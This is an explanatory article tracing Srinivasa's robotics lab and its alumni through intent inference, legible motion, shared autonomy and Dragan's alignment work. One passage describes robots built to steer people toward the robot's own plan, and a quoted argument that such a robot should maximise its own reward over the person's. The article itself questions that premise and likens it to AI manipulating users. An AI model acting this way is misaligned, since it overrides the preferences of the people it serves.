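# Siddhartha Srinivasa's influence through Anca Dragan, Stefanos Nikolaidis and other former lab members

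## Srinivasa's laboratory and its model of human intent

Siddhartha Srinivasa is a roboticist at the University of Washington and the founder of the Personal Robotics Lab, which builds robots to work with and around people. Members of the lab developed one method for a robot to estimate a person's goal from the person's movements, and another for a robot to move so that a person can quickly work out the robot's goal. Both methods assume that people act more or less efficiently, with some error. Both also raise the practical question of what a machine should do with its guess about a person's intent, which lab members went on to answer in different ways. Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to, face much the same question, and Anca Dragan, who developed the two methods with Srinivasa, later moved into that field.

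### The laboratory and its members

Srinivasa founded the lab in 2005 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he spent 18 years, and moved to Seattle in 2017, according to his University of Washington biography. The technology news site GeekWire reported that more than a dozen researchers moved with him. He also co-founded Berkshire Grey, which automates the handling of goods, and worked there from 2014 to 2017. In 2018 he started Amazon's Robotics AI organisation, where he led about 400 people, and in November 2022 he joined Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, as a distinguished engineer. In 2025 he spoke to GeekWire about his new post as a venture partner at Madrona, a Seattle investment firm, which he took up while still a professor and head of the lab.

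According to the Personal Robotics Lab's alumni list, Dragan earned a doctorate there in 2015, Shervin Javdani in 2017 and Stefanos Nikolaidis in 2018. Henny Admoni, who had earlier been a graduate intern from Yale, was a postdoctoral fellow from 2015 to 2017, and Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee was one from 2017 to 2021. The distinction matters when judging Srinivasa's influence, because postdoctoral fellows arrive with doctorates from elsewhere and habits already formed. Ideas also passed between junior members of the lab. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, a thesis whose committee Srinivasa chaired, Dragan (2015) thanked Admoni as a collaborator and counted Nikolaidis among the students she had mentored.

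### How a robot infers a goal

Intent inference means estimating a person's goal from their actions. If a hand moves across a table that holds two cups, an onlooker can usually tell which cup it will pick up before it arrives. To let a robot do the same, the lab used the noisily rational model, which many researchers call the Boltzmann model. It assumes that people are more likely to choose paths with lower cost but sometimes err. The probability of a path is proportional to exp(−C), where C is its cost, such as its length or the effort it takes, so a path whose cost is one unit higher is about 2.7 times less likely. The model has to allow for error because if people always took the lowest-cost path, a hand that wavered slightly would be impossible under every goal, and the robot could conclude nothing from it.

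Bayes' rule then turns a forecast of movements from goals into an estimate of goals from movements. For each goal, the robot computes how probable the observed movement would be if that were the goal, and multiplies the result by how probable the goal seemed beforehand. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, treat the probability of the movement as a share: of all the paths from the start to the goal, each weighted by its probability, the fraction that begin with the stretch already seen. An arm with many joints has far too many paths to add up. If the cost is roughly quadratic, though, the cheapest path can stand in for the whole sum, and the rule becomes

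P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q,G) + V(S,G))

Here S is the start, Q is the point the hand has reached, and C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far. V(Q,G) and V(S,G) are the lowest possible costs of reaching the goal G from Q and from S, and P(G) is the prior probability of G. The exponent is the negative of the detour's size, which is the extra cost of going to G this way instead of taking the best route from the start.

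In one example, a hand is reaching for one of two equally likely cups, A and B. The lowest-cost path from the start to either cup has a cost of 10, and the hand's path so far has a cost of 5.

| Path | Remaining cost to A | Remaining cost to B | Detour if the goal is A | Detour if the goal is B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Exaggerated | 5.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.82 |

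On the direct path, cup A gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 and cup B a weight of exp(−0.5) = 0.607, so the probability of A is 1/1.607, or 0.62. On the exaggerated path, the weights are 0.607 and 0.135, and the probability of A rises to 0.82. The exaggeration increases the total cost of the trip to A from 10 to 10.5. These probabilities depend on the scale of the costs, which sets how reliably the model assumes people take the best route. Multiplying every cost by ten raises the probability of A on the direct path to 0.99, because the model then assumes people hardly ever stray from that route. The model also leaves out people's systematic errors.

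The lab built this rule largely from other researchers' work. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find the reward function, or rule for scoring outcomes, that an agent's behaviour maximises. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Many reward functions fit any one behaviour, and in 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon dealt with this ambiguity by using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probability distribution over paths that assumes least beyond the data. The lab took the exponential form from that work. In 2009 Ziebart, Srinivasa and others used it to predict where pedestrians were heading. In *Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) credit the pedestrian study and explain why they had to adapt its method. It computes values over a flat map, which becomes intractable in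 the many dimensions of a robot arm, so they used the quadratic shortcut.

Psychologists had already reached a similar idea. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra argued from the 1990s that people, including infants, expect others to pursue their goals by efficient means. In 2009 Chris Baker and colleagues modelled the understanding of actions as planning in reverse, in which an observer infers the goal from the actions. Dragan and Srinivasa mainly put the idea to a new use, having a robot plan its own movement around the inference an observer would make.

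### Legible and predictable motion

Most robots plan what Dragan calls functional motion, which reaches the goal without hitting anything but ignores anyone watching. For robots that people do watch, *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had tended to conflate. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, while legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early. In the cups example, the direct path is predictable because it is the most efficient way to A, but the exaggerated path, which swings away from B, is more legible. The two properties conflict only when the scene is ambiguous. If the cups were at opposite ends of the table, the direct path would soon show which one the robot was reaching for.

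A planner for predictable motion minimises the cost C. A planner for legible motion maximises the probability of the true goal, averaged over the whole movement, with extra weight on the early part because any path reveals the goal by the end. The exaggerated sideways bend results from this optimisation and was not programmed explicitly. Disney animators had long used exaggeration for the same purpose.

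The optimisation can also go too far. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that legibility rose in practice only while the path stayed within a certain distance of the expected one. Beyond that limit the motion confused people, and their confidence about the robot's intent fell. This happens because the formula divides all the probability among the goals on its list, so an absurdly bent path can still raise the score of cup A as long as it makes cup B look worse. A person, however, can also conclude that the robot is broken or has some other goal. The planner therefore needs a constraint, a "trust region", that keeps the motion from becoming too surprising.

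The first experiment on the distinction used online videos. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa compared a predictable and a legible reach by three characters: a dot on a screen, the lab's two-armed robot HERB (Home Exploring Robot Butler) and a human actor. Participants drew the path they expected and rated from 1 to 7 how well the movement matched their expectations. To measure legibility, the researchers tracked how many people had identified the correct goal as the movement went on. The results supported the prediction that the two properties can contradict each other. Different people also expected different movements from a machine as complicated as HERB, so no single cost function can be the right model of "the observer".

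In 2015, for *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot rather than watch one on video. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which and gather the matching ingredients. Each participant did the task three times, once each with functional, predictable and legible motion, and filled four orders each time. The third order was the main test, because the cups stood close together and the participant did not know which was next.

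In that test legible motion cut coordination time, the time a participant took to infer the right cup, by 33% compared with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. Twelve preferred legible motion to both predictable and functional motion. But total task time did not differ significantly (p = .27), partly because some participants guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to make sure. In the order where the cups stood well apart, legible motion made no difference. Functional motion did much worse than either, but the researchers had deliberately chosen the least legible from a small set of functional paths, to show the harm that misleading motion can do.

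In the questionnaires, participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, and their ratings of the two properties were strongly correlated (r = .91). Some called the roundabout path "direct" or "efficient". When the researchers showed videos of the two motions to 16 other people, who did not need to infer anything, about 70% picked the predictable one as closer to what they expected. So people who needed to read the robot's intent seem to have decided afterwards that the helpful movement was the one they would have expected. Asking people what they expect may therefore not reliably reveal their expectations.

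The 2013 definition is still in use. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, build on it to make legibility adjustable. They trained a generative model on paths scored from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as legible as possible), so that a robot can show its goal to a colleague or hide it in an adversarial setting. They tested the model in simulation, without human participants. The 2015 study had left for later the question of whether motion is the best channel, and *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) addresses it by comparing body motion with lights, text and audio.

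A more troubling line of work concerns what people do once they have read the robot's intent. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and to push it towards the right hole when they saw fit. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of trials, and its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately obscure. People withheld corrections that the less competent robot needed and gave the more competent one corrections it did not need, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Algorithms that learn from corrections commonly treat the absence of a correction as approval. In this study, it partly reflected people's judgement of the robot's general competence, so a robot that treated it as information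 about the task would learn the task incorrectly.

### Sharing control with an operator

The inference works equally well with the roles reversed. In teleoperation a person steers a robot arm through a joystick or some other interface, usually slowly and clumsily, and the robot could help if it knew what the person was reaching for. Dragan used the same model for this that she had used for legibility, except that the robot was now the observer and the operator the one in motion. The result was a form of shared autonomy, the control of a robot by a combination of a person's input and the robot's own decisions. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, called their version policy blending:

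robot action = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the operator's command, P is the action the robot would take towards the predicted goal, and α ranges from 0 (full operator control) to 1 (full robot control) and should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. The formula covers many earlier systems, such as those that take over close to the target, which differ only in how they set α. Dragan also proved that blending cannot leave the arm stuck where no command can move it, unless the robot's action always exactly cancels the operator's command.

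Dragan and Srinivasa tested how readily a robot should take over by having eight students steer HERB with their own arm movements to grasp the farther of two objects. A timid mode gave more help as the robot's confidence in its guess of the target rose, but never took full control. An aggressive mode took over once confidence passed a threshold. The researchers also varied whether the grasp was easy or hard and whether the guess was right or wrong. When the guess was wrong, the timid mode was faster and the students preferred it. On hard grasps with a right guess, the aggressive mode was faster for every student. Opinions split on easy grasps with a right guess, where some students accepted a slightly slower arm to feel in control.

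The aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer on average, but this figure is not very informative by itself because the robot was wrong in half the tasks by design. Dragan's thesis gives a more useful result, that on these data aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This threshold is a rough guide at best, since the experiment used eight students and one robot. The experiment also did not test the Bayesian inference described above. The researchers needed to control when the robot erred, so they either gave it the goal or had it guess the nearest object, and they measured confidence by how close the arm had come to the predicted target. The results are therefore evidence about the blending, but do not show how often a real prediction would be good enough to justify taking over.

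Operators had different ideas of an efficient path. Some went straight for the object, while others moved along one dimension at a time. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that the robot should learn each user's cost function as it went along, but they saw that its help would interfere with this learning, because an operator fighting a mistaken robot does not move as he or she would alone. By 2013, in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, they had concluded that the amount of help should depend on the user as well as on the robot's confidence. Their method also predicts a single goal and helps only with that one, even when another is nearly as likely. Javdani later proposed an alternative that plans for all the possible goals at once.

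The students' comments raised the issue of legibility again. After seeing the robot make mistakes, they did not trust the aggressive mode and could not tell from its motion whether it was right. Others followed the arm's movement without realising that they no longer controlled it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) combines the lab's early work on legibility and shared autonomy, so that the arm's assistance also shows the operator which goal the robot has inferred. The paper compares this method with ordinary shared control in a study of 15 people, who used a six-jointed arm to reach for one of two objects placed so close together that the approach to either began in nearly the same direction.

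## How Javdani, Nikolaidis, Admoni and Bhattacharjee changed the approach

Policy blending gives an operator little help until the robot is confident of a single goal, which in a cluttered scene may not happen until the arm has almost reached it. Four later members of the lab still wanted the robot to infer what a person wants, but changed how it makes or uses that inference. Javdani had the robot help with several possible goals at once. Nikolaidis had it account for people changing their plans in response to the robot, and sometimes encourage them to do so. Admoni looked for signs of intent in people's gaze as well as their hand movements, and Bhattacharjee asked people with mobility impairments how much they wanted a robot to do on its own.

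### Helping before the goal is certain

Many movements are useful for more than one goal. An arm that must cross a table to reach either of two cups can cover most of the distance before it matters which cup the operator wants. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) used this observation to frame assistance as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the robot can see the arm and the objects but not the goal. The robot treats each joystick command as evidence, uses the noisily rational model to update the probability of every goal, and looks for the action with the lowest expected cost. Kris Hauser had published a system in 2013 that also assisted with a range of possible goals, but it required the cost to be squared distance. Javdani's version accepts any cost function from which the robot can compute the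 remaining cost to each goal.

An exact solution is out of reach for an arm that moves continuously, because the robot would have to plan for everything it might later learn. Javdani therefore used an existing shortcut called hindsight optimization. For each goal, the robot works out what an action would cost if that goal were the right one, and then averages the results:

Q(b,a,u) = Σ b(g)·Q_g(x,a,u)

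Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the position of the arm, u is the operator's command and a is the robot's action. Q_g is the cost of taking that action now and acting as well as possible for goal g afterwards. The robot picks the action with the lowest average cost. The true problem is to find the single strategy with the lowest average cost across the goals. The shortcut instead averages the costs of the best strategy for each goal, as if the robot were about to learn the operator's goal, so its estimate is never higher than the true cost.

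If the robot estimates a 55% chance that the operator wants one cup and a 45% chance for the other, and cost is proportional to distance, the best action is a weighted average of full-speed movement towards each cup. When the cups lie 30 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead, the arm advances at 87% of full speed and drifts slightly towards the more likely one. When the hand is directly between the cups, the two movements nearly cancel, so the robot contributes only 10% of full speed and leaves the decision to the operator. Policy blending may give little help in both cases because the robot is only 55% confident in its prediction.

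The shortcut assumes that all uncertainty will end at the next step, so it assigns no value to gathering information, and the robot never moves just to see how the operator responds. Javdani considered this acceptable because the operator supplies commands all the time anyway, and an arm that moved to wherever those commands would be most informative would be frustrating to use. He also made the robot infer the goal only from the operator's commands, not from the arm's path. Otherwise the robot's own help towards a cup would count as evidence that the operator wanted that cup, and its confidence would grow without any new information from the operator.

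In 2015 ten people, all with experience in robotics, used both methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimization (p = .006) and moved the joysticks less (p = .021). Yet they leaned towards blending, with an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), although with so few people the difference from neutral was not significant. They also felt more in control with blending. One participant admitted to being a little quicker with hindsight optimization but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

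A harder task produced a different preference. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, recruited 23 able-bodied people to position a fork, held by a commercial assistive arm, above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so participants had to keep switching modes, as users of such arms do today. With hindsight optimization they took 18.5 seconds on average. Blending took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start helping, and gave no help for 69% of the time. Participants now ranked hindsight optimization above blending (p = .006), and 8 of the 22 in the analysis never switched modes with it. The probable reason is that the tedious part, turning the fork to point downwards, came first and was the same for every bite, so a robot could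 do it without knowing which bite the person wanted.

This comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The blending system measured confidence by distance to the nearest target, so it could not help from far away even when the operator's commands were clear. With hindsight optimization, if the camera system got a bite's position wrong, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot at the end of the movement while the person tried to correct it.

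Results were also mixed when person and robot worked side by side. In a gift-wrapping experiment with 28 people, HERB stamped boxes while the participant tied ribbons round them. With hindsight optimization, the robot's hand never came within 8 centimetres of the participant's, the distance the researchers counted as a collision. A robot that predicted one goal and committed to it was that close 0.44% of the time. But the job took 65.9 seconds with hindsight optimization and 60.6 with the single-goal method, because constant replanning slowed the arm. Javdani later moved to Aurora Innovation, a developer of self-driving vehicles, and the Personal Robotics Lab's alumni list still shows him there.

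### People who adapt to the robot

Javdani's model treats the operator's goal as fixed and assumes that the operator ignores the robot's help. But some of his participants who liked hindsight optimization let the arm do most of the work and used the joystick only to correct it. Nikolaidis made this kind of adaptation his main subject. He had earlier worked with Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on cross-training, in which a person and a robot swap roles so that the robot learns how the person likes a job done. By the end of his doctorate, he no longer thought the robot should always comply with those preferences. In his thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) argued that robots with access to a great deal of information should consider the quality of people's decisions and actively guide them.

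In his standard example, a person and HERB carry a table out of a room. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) suppose that it is better for the robot to face the door, because its sensor can then see the way out. The person does not know this and may start turning the table the other way. The model describes each person by their adaptability, the probability that someone who sees the robot following a different plan will switch to it at the next step. It also assumes that people consider only the last few steps, set at three in the main experiment.

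The robot has to infer adaptability from how disagreements go. Suppose it starts with equal weight on the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.5. If the person sees the robot's plan and sticks to their own, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each value by one minus that value, and the average falls to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to 0.17. If the person had switched straight away, the average would have risen to 0.75. The robot weighs the benefit of the better exit against the risk of a stand-off in which the table does not move. In practice it begins by turning the table its own way, partly to test the person, and gives in once it is confident that the person will not. Hindsight optimization would never make a move to test the person.

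To test the model, the researchers recruited 69 people online, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The table started at a slight angle that made the worse exit look closer, and the analysis included only people who preferred that exit. With the adaptive robot, 57% eventually followed the robot's plan, compared with 26% of those who had cross-trained with the robot (p = .036). A third group worked with a robot that never gave way, so they could finish only by doing as it did. People trusted that robot less than the adaptive one (p = .048), but their satisfaction did not differ significantly. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, an earlier account of the experiment by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, quotes a participant who called the unyielding robot "stubborn".

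Follow-up experiments showed a drawback of having the robot give way. When 43 people repeated the table task, those who had refused to adapt the first time trusted the robot more than before, but only 13% of them changed their plan. Another 58 people did the table task and then a hallway task, in which they and the robot had to pass on opposite sides. Of those who had refused to adapt at the table, 79% refused again in the hallway, and some explained that they knew HERB would eventually move. Only half of those who had adapted at the table did so in the hallway.

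The hallway task also shows that the robot can change people's behaviour without being right. To create a conflict, the researchers made the robot favour whichever side the participant had chosen. In a separate experiment with 65 people, 48% moved over for the robot, not far below the rate in the table task.

Nikolaidis also brought the idea back to joystick control. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), fixing the user's assumed adaptability at 0 gives a robot that always assists with the user's goal, and fixing it at 1 gives a robot that always heads for the goal it rates best. Estimating adaptability during the task led to better performance than assistance alone, with comparable trust. Fixing it at 1 necessarily gave the best performance, but users trusted that robot less.

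### Searching for failures

Nikolaidis then joined the University of Southern California, where he worked on a problem that affects all of these experiments. A few dozen people facing one or two arrangements of objects are unlikely to encounter the situation in which a method fails. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used a computer to search for such situations, varying the positions of two bottles and the path of a simulated user. They sorted cases into a grid, by the distance between the bottles and by how far the user strayed from the best path, and looked for the worst failure in each cell, because a search for the single worst case would just find a user who keeps pushing the wrong way. The program made new cases by slightly altering those already in the grid. After 10,000 simulated trials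 it had filled 63% of the cells, compared with 48% for random sampling.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested Javdani's method, partly because it had worked so reliably for them. It failed, as expected, when the bottles were close together and the user's commands were erratic. But it also failed with an almost perfect user if one bottle stood closely behind the other. The arm stopped at the front bottle and stayed there until the ten-second limit ran out. The cause was the cost function, which Javdani had specified by hand so that the arm would slow down for the final grasp. Near the front bottle, the robot calculated that this was almost certainly the goal, and its pull towards the bottle cancelled the simulated user's gentle push onwards. A real user could have overcome this by pushing as hard as possible against the robot. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the part of the cost function that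 decreased near an object, the problem disappeared.

The same technique confirmed a known danger of policy blending. If the operator steers round one side of an obstacle and the robot steers round the other, averaging their two safe commands can drive the robot into it. Hindsight optimization avoided these collisions because the robot's planner alone determined the motion.

In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023), Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues made the search more efficient by training a neural network to predict the outcomes of simulated trials and running the full simulation only on cases selected using its predictions. This made longer tasks practical, such as a person labeling packages while a robot stamps them. In one failure, two packages behind the robot made the package in front the best choice on average, so the arm went for the same package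 as the person. The researchers recreated four failures on a real arm, with a person copying the simulated movements. This showed that such failures can happen outside a simulation, but not how often they would happen when people move freely.

### Reading intent from gaze

All these methods infer intent from a person's movements or commands. Eye gaze offered a second source of evidence, and Admoni had studied gaze between people and robots for her doctorate at Yale before she joined Srinivasa's lab. Participants in the 2017 feeding experiment wore an eye tracker, but the robot did not use its data, which was recorded only for later analysis. Admoni worked on using gaze to infer intent with her student Reuben Aronson after she joined the faculty at Carnegie Mellon, where she leads her own laboratory.

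Gaze could help predict an operator's goal because people tend to look at an object before they reach for it, while joystick input often doesn't show what they want. An operator lowering the arm gives the same command whichever bite they are after, and one switching modes gives no direction at all. In *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation* (2021), Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, to infer the goal from the order of a person's glances. It predicted goals better than joystick input did, and better than models that pooled the glances regardless of order.

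Aronson and Admoni then built gaze into the assistance itself, in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (2022). They found that joystick input is a good guide to people's goals when they behave as the noisily rational model predicts, but a poorer one when they have to switch modes. Assistance improved when gaze supplied a prediction earlier in the task. Assistance based on gaze alone worked badly, as one would expect, since people also look at obstacles, the arm and things they don't intend to pick up. The result supports using gaze to supplement the joystick, particularly early in a movement.

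### How much autonomy users want

The participants in Javdani's feeding experiment could all have picked up a fork themselves, whereas Bhattacharjee worked with the people such robots are meant for. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues asked people with mobility impairments about feeding robots that might make mistakes and that made more or fewer decisions themselves, such as how to pick up a bite and when to bring it to the mouth. Participants did not prefer a partly autonomous robot to one with little autonomy. They favoured voice control when eating alone but a web interface when eating in company. Those with less severe limitations seemed to expect more of the robot. A level of assistance fixed in advance by an engineer would therefore suit few of them.

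Bhattacharjee now runs a laboratory at Cornell University that develops robots for physical care. Its 2025 system, FEAST, lets users change the robot's behaviour themselves. The arm can switch between feeding, giving drinks and wiping the mouth, and users can control it through a web page, head gestures or buttons. They can also ask for changes in ordinary language. A large language model translates these requests into adjustments to predefined behaviours, which limits what it can alter and makes the changes easier to inspect. Two people who need help with eating, and who had helped develop the system, each used it at home for three meals and adapted it to their needs.

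Srinivasa's lab in Washington reached a similar conclusion that year. Amal Nanavati, who completed a doctorate there in 2025, led trials reported in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-Assisted Feeding System for Out-of-Lab Use*. Five people with motor impairments and one community researcher, a disabled collaborator on the project, used the robot to feed themselves meals of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One community researcher then used it at home for five days and ten meals. Unforeseen problems kept arising, but users could overcome many of them by taking more control when they needed to. FEAST puts more emphasis on changing the robot's behaviour to suit the user, while the Washington system puts more on letting the user step in when something goes wrong.

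### Whether to act, steer or leave the choice

Javdani's robot acts on its guess about the person's goal, Nikolaidis's may steer the person towards a different goal, and Bhattacharjee's leaves more of the decision to the person. Better predictions of the kind Admoni sought would help any of these robots, but they are not enough to decide which approach is right.

The 2017 feeding experiment is the best evidence on whether a robot should act for users or leave the choice to them, because in one condition a fully autonomous robot picked the bite itself. That robot was the fastest and required no effort from participants. They still ranked it below plain joystick control on average, though the difference was not significant, and one complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Hindsight optimization did better because its early help, such as turning the fork, left the choice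 of bite open. Early help is less useful when the possible goals require different movements from the start.

Steering requires a stronger premise. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), a shorter overview with the same title as the thesis, states that a robot with information its partner lacks should maximise its own reward function, not the person's. This is reasonable for the table, since both partners want it out of the room and the robot knows something relevant about its sensor. It would make little sense for the marshmallow, where the goal is to satisfy the person's preference. The 57% is also weaker evidence for steering than it appears, because the researchers decided in advance which exit was better, and the hallway experiment shows that many people give way even when the robot has no good reason. AI systems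 that manipulate their users raise the same worry. The table experiment also didn't include a robot that simply explained why its way was better.

Leaving all control to the user also has a drawback. Direct control demanded the most joystick movement in the 2017 experiment, and every extra command is a burden for someone with little strength or movement. The 2025 trials suggest a compromise in which the robot does the routine work and the user decides when to intervene. They are closer to daily life than any of the earlier experiments, but the home trials of the two systems involved only three people in total, all collaborators on the projects.

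## Anca Dragan's path from robot motion to AI safety

The robots in Srinivasa's lab mostly chose from a list of goals that an engineer had given them. After leaving the lab in 2015, Dragan turned to cases where nobody can write such a list. A household robot or a self-driving car needs a measure of what counts as doing well, and people are bad at specifying one.

### From Carnegie Mellon to Google DeepMind

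Dragan, who is Romanian, graduated in computer science from Jacobs University in Germany (now Constructor University) in 2009, according to the university's alumni profile, *Anca Dragan*. After her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, she joined the University of California, Berkeley, in 2015 and set up the InterACT lab. She also helped found the Berkeley AI Research Lab, according to an undated biography, also titled *Anca Dragan*, from her years as an assistant professor. The biography lists her as a co-principal investigator of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016.

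In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalled that she also spent one day a week for six years at Waymo, the self-driving car company. The work gave her everyday examples of objectives that are hard to define, such as keeping passengers comfortable or not frightening people. Crossing a double line is illegal in California, for instance, but a car should sometimes do it.

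In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk from December 2023, Dragan (2023) announced that she was taking leave from Berkeley to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind because of the growing capabilities of AI. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI published this talk and one from 2024, and appears to have swapped their titles, because the 2023 talk concerns errors in models of human behaviour and the 2024 talk concerns how AI systems might come to pursue harmful goals. FAR.AI's undated profile, *Anca Dragan*, lists the same post at Google DeepMind and an associate professorship at Berkeley. On 13 October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the safety and security of Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

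### From known goals to an unknown reward function

When a robot guesses which of two cups a person wants, the cost function is fixed and only the goal is unknown. Now suppose the robot is carrying a full cup past a laptop. The person may care about speed, about keeping the cup upright and about keeping it away from the laptop, in proportions the robot doesn't know. A common way to express this is a weighted sum:

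R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

Each f is a feature the robot can measure, such as the distance to the laptop, and each w is an unknown weight. The robot applies Bayes' rule as before, but now compares all possible sets of weights instead of two cups. It is estimating what makes any outcome good, including outcomes the person has never shown it. It can still go wrong if the person cares about something missing from the list of features.

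Dragan described this as redefining the AI problem. Researchers used to assume that a reward function "falls from the sky" and that the agent's job was to maximise it. In the new version, the reward function is in a person's head, and the agent has to maximise it without seeing it, using what the person does and says as evidence.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Dragan turned this into a formal model, now often called an assistance game. At every step, a human and a robot each choose an action, and the two actions determine how the situation changes. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ is the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ.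 Both try to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

In Javdani's hindsight optimization, a robot already acted under uncertainty about a person's goal. The assistance game adds a person who takes the robot's learning into account. The paper illustrates this with a person who values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

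A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. So the person does better by giving up 0.02 to inform the robot. Legible motion involves the same trade, but there the robot accepts a slightly worse path so that its partner can read its intent. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves this out because it assumes people act as they would alone.

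### Learning from comparisons

People can often judge behaviour that they could not demonstrate. Dorsa Sadigh, Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia used this in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), in which a person sees two simulated drives, A and B, and picks the better one. The probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

This is the noisily rational model again, with exp(R) in place of exp(−C). A comparison has only two options to add up, so it doesn't require the kind of approximation that Dragan and Srinivasa used for paths. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the rewards. Under the model, a person chooses a drive that is one unit better 73% of the time, and one that is three units better 95% of the time.

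Suppose a car's software starts with a 0.5 probability that its passenger cares more about a wide gap to other cars than about speed. Drive A is faster and drive B leaves more room. A is better by one unit if the passenger cares more about speed, and B is better by one unit if the gap matters more. When the passenger picks B, the probability that the gap matters more rises to 0.73, and a second such choice raises it to 0.88. Sadigh's program also chose which drives to compare, so that each answer would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible.

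Dragan has described Sadigh's work as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "before it was cool", referring to the technique that AI companies later used to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. The two are similar, but RLHF reached language models largely by another route. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a neural network on people's comparisons of short video clips, then used its scores to train agents in Atari games and simulated robotics. They used the same formula as Sadigh and credited earlier preference-learning research by Riad Akrour and colleagues. OpenAI then extended the approach to text. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the formula for paired comparisons in 1952, long before both 2017 papers, so its use in training chatbots is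 not evidence that the method came from Srinivasa's lab.

### Instructions and surroundings as evidence

If people are bad at writing reward functions, a machine should not take a written one literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others, treats the engineer's reward function as one more noisily rational choice:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

V measures how good the resulting behaviour would be, by the engineer's true standards, in the situations the engineer had in mind. The number β sets the engineer's assumed reliability.

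In the standard example, an engineer trains a robot to cross grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Since the training ground had no lava, the robot would have behaved the same way there whatever value the engineer put on lava. The written reward therefore contains no information about lava, and the robot should remain unsure about it. An unsure robot might still cross the lava if it maximises its average estimate of the reward. In the paper, the robot therefore plans cautiously, giving weight to the worse possibilities. As a result, it will also avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless.

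Dragan later drew a similar lesson for language models. If people like a few emojis in an answer, a reward model may learn that more are always better, and training then fills every answer with them. A system that tracked its uncertainty would account for having evidence only about small numbers of emojis. Dragan added that tracking uncertainty does not help when the feedback is systematically biased.

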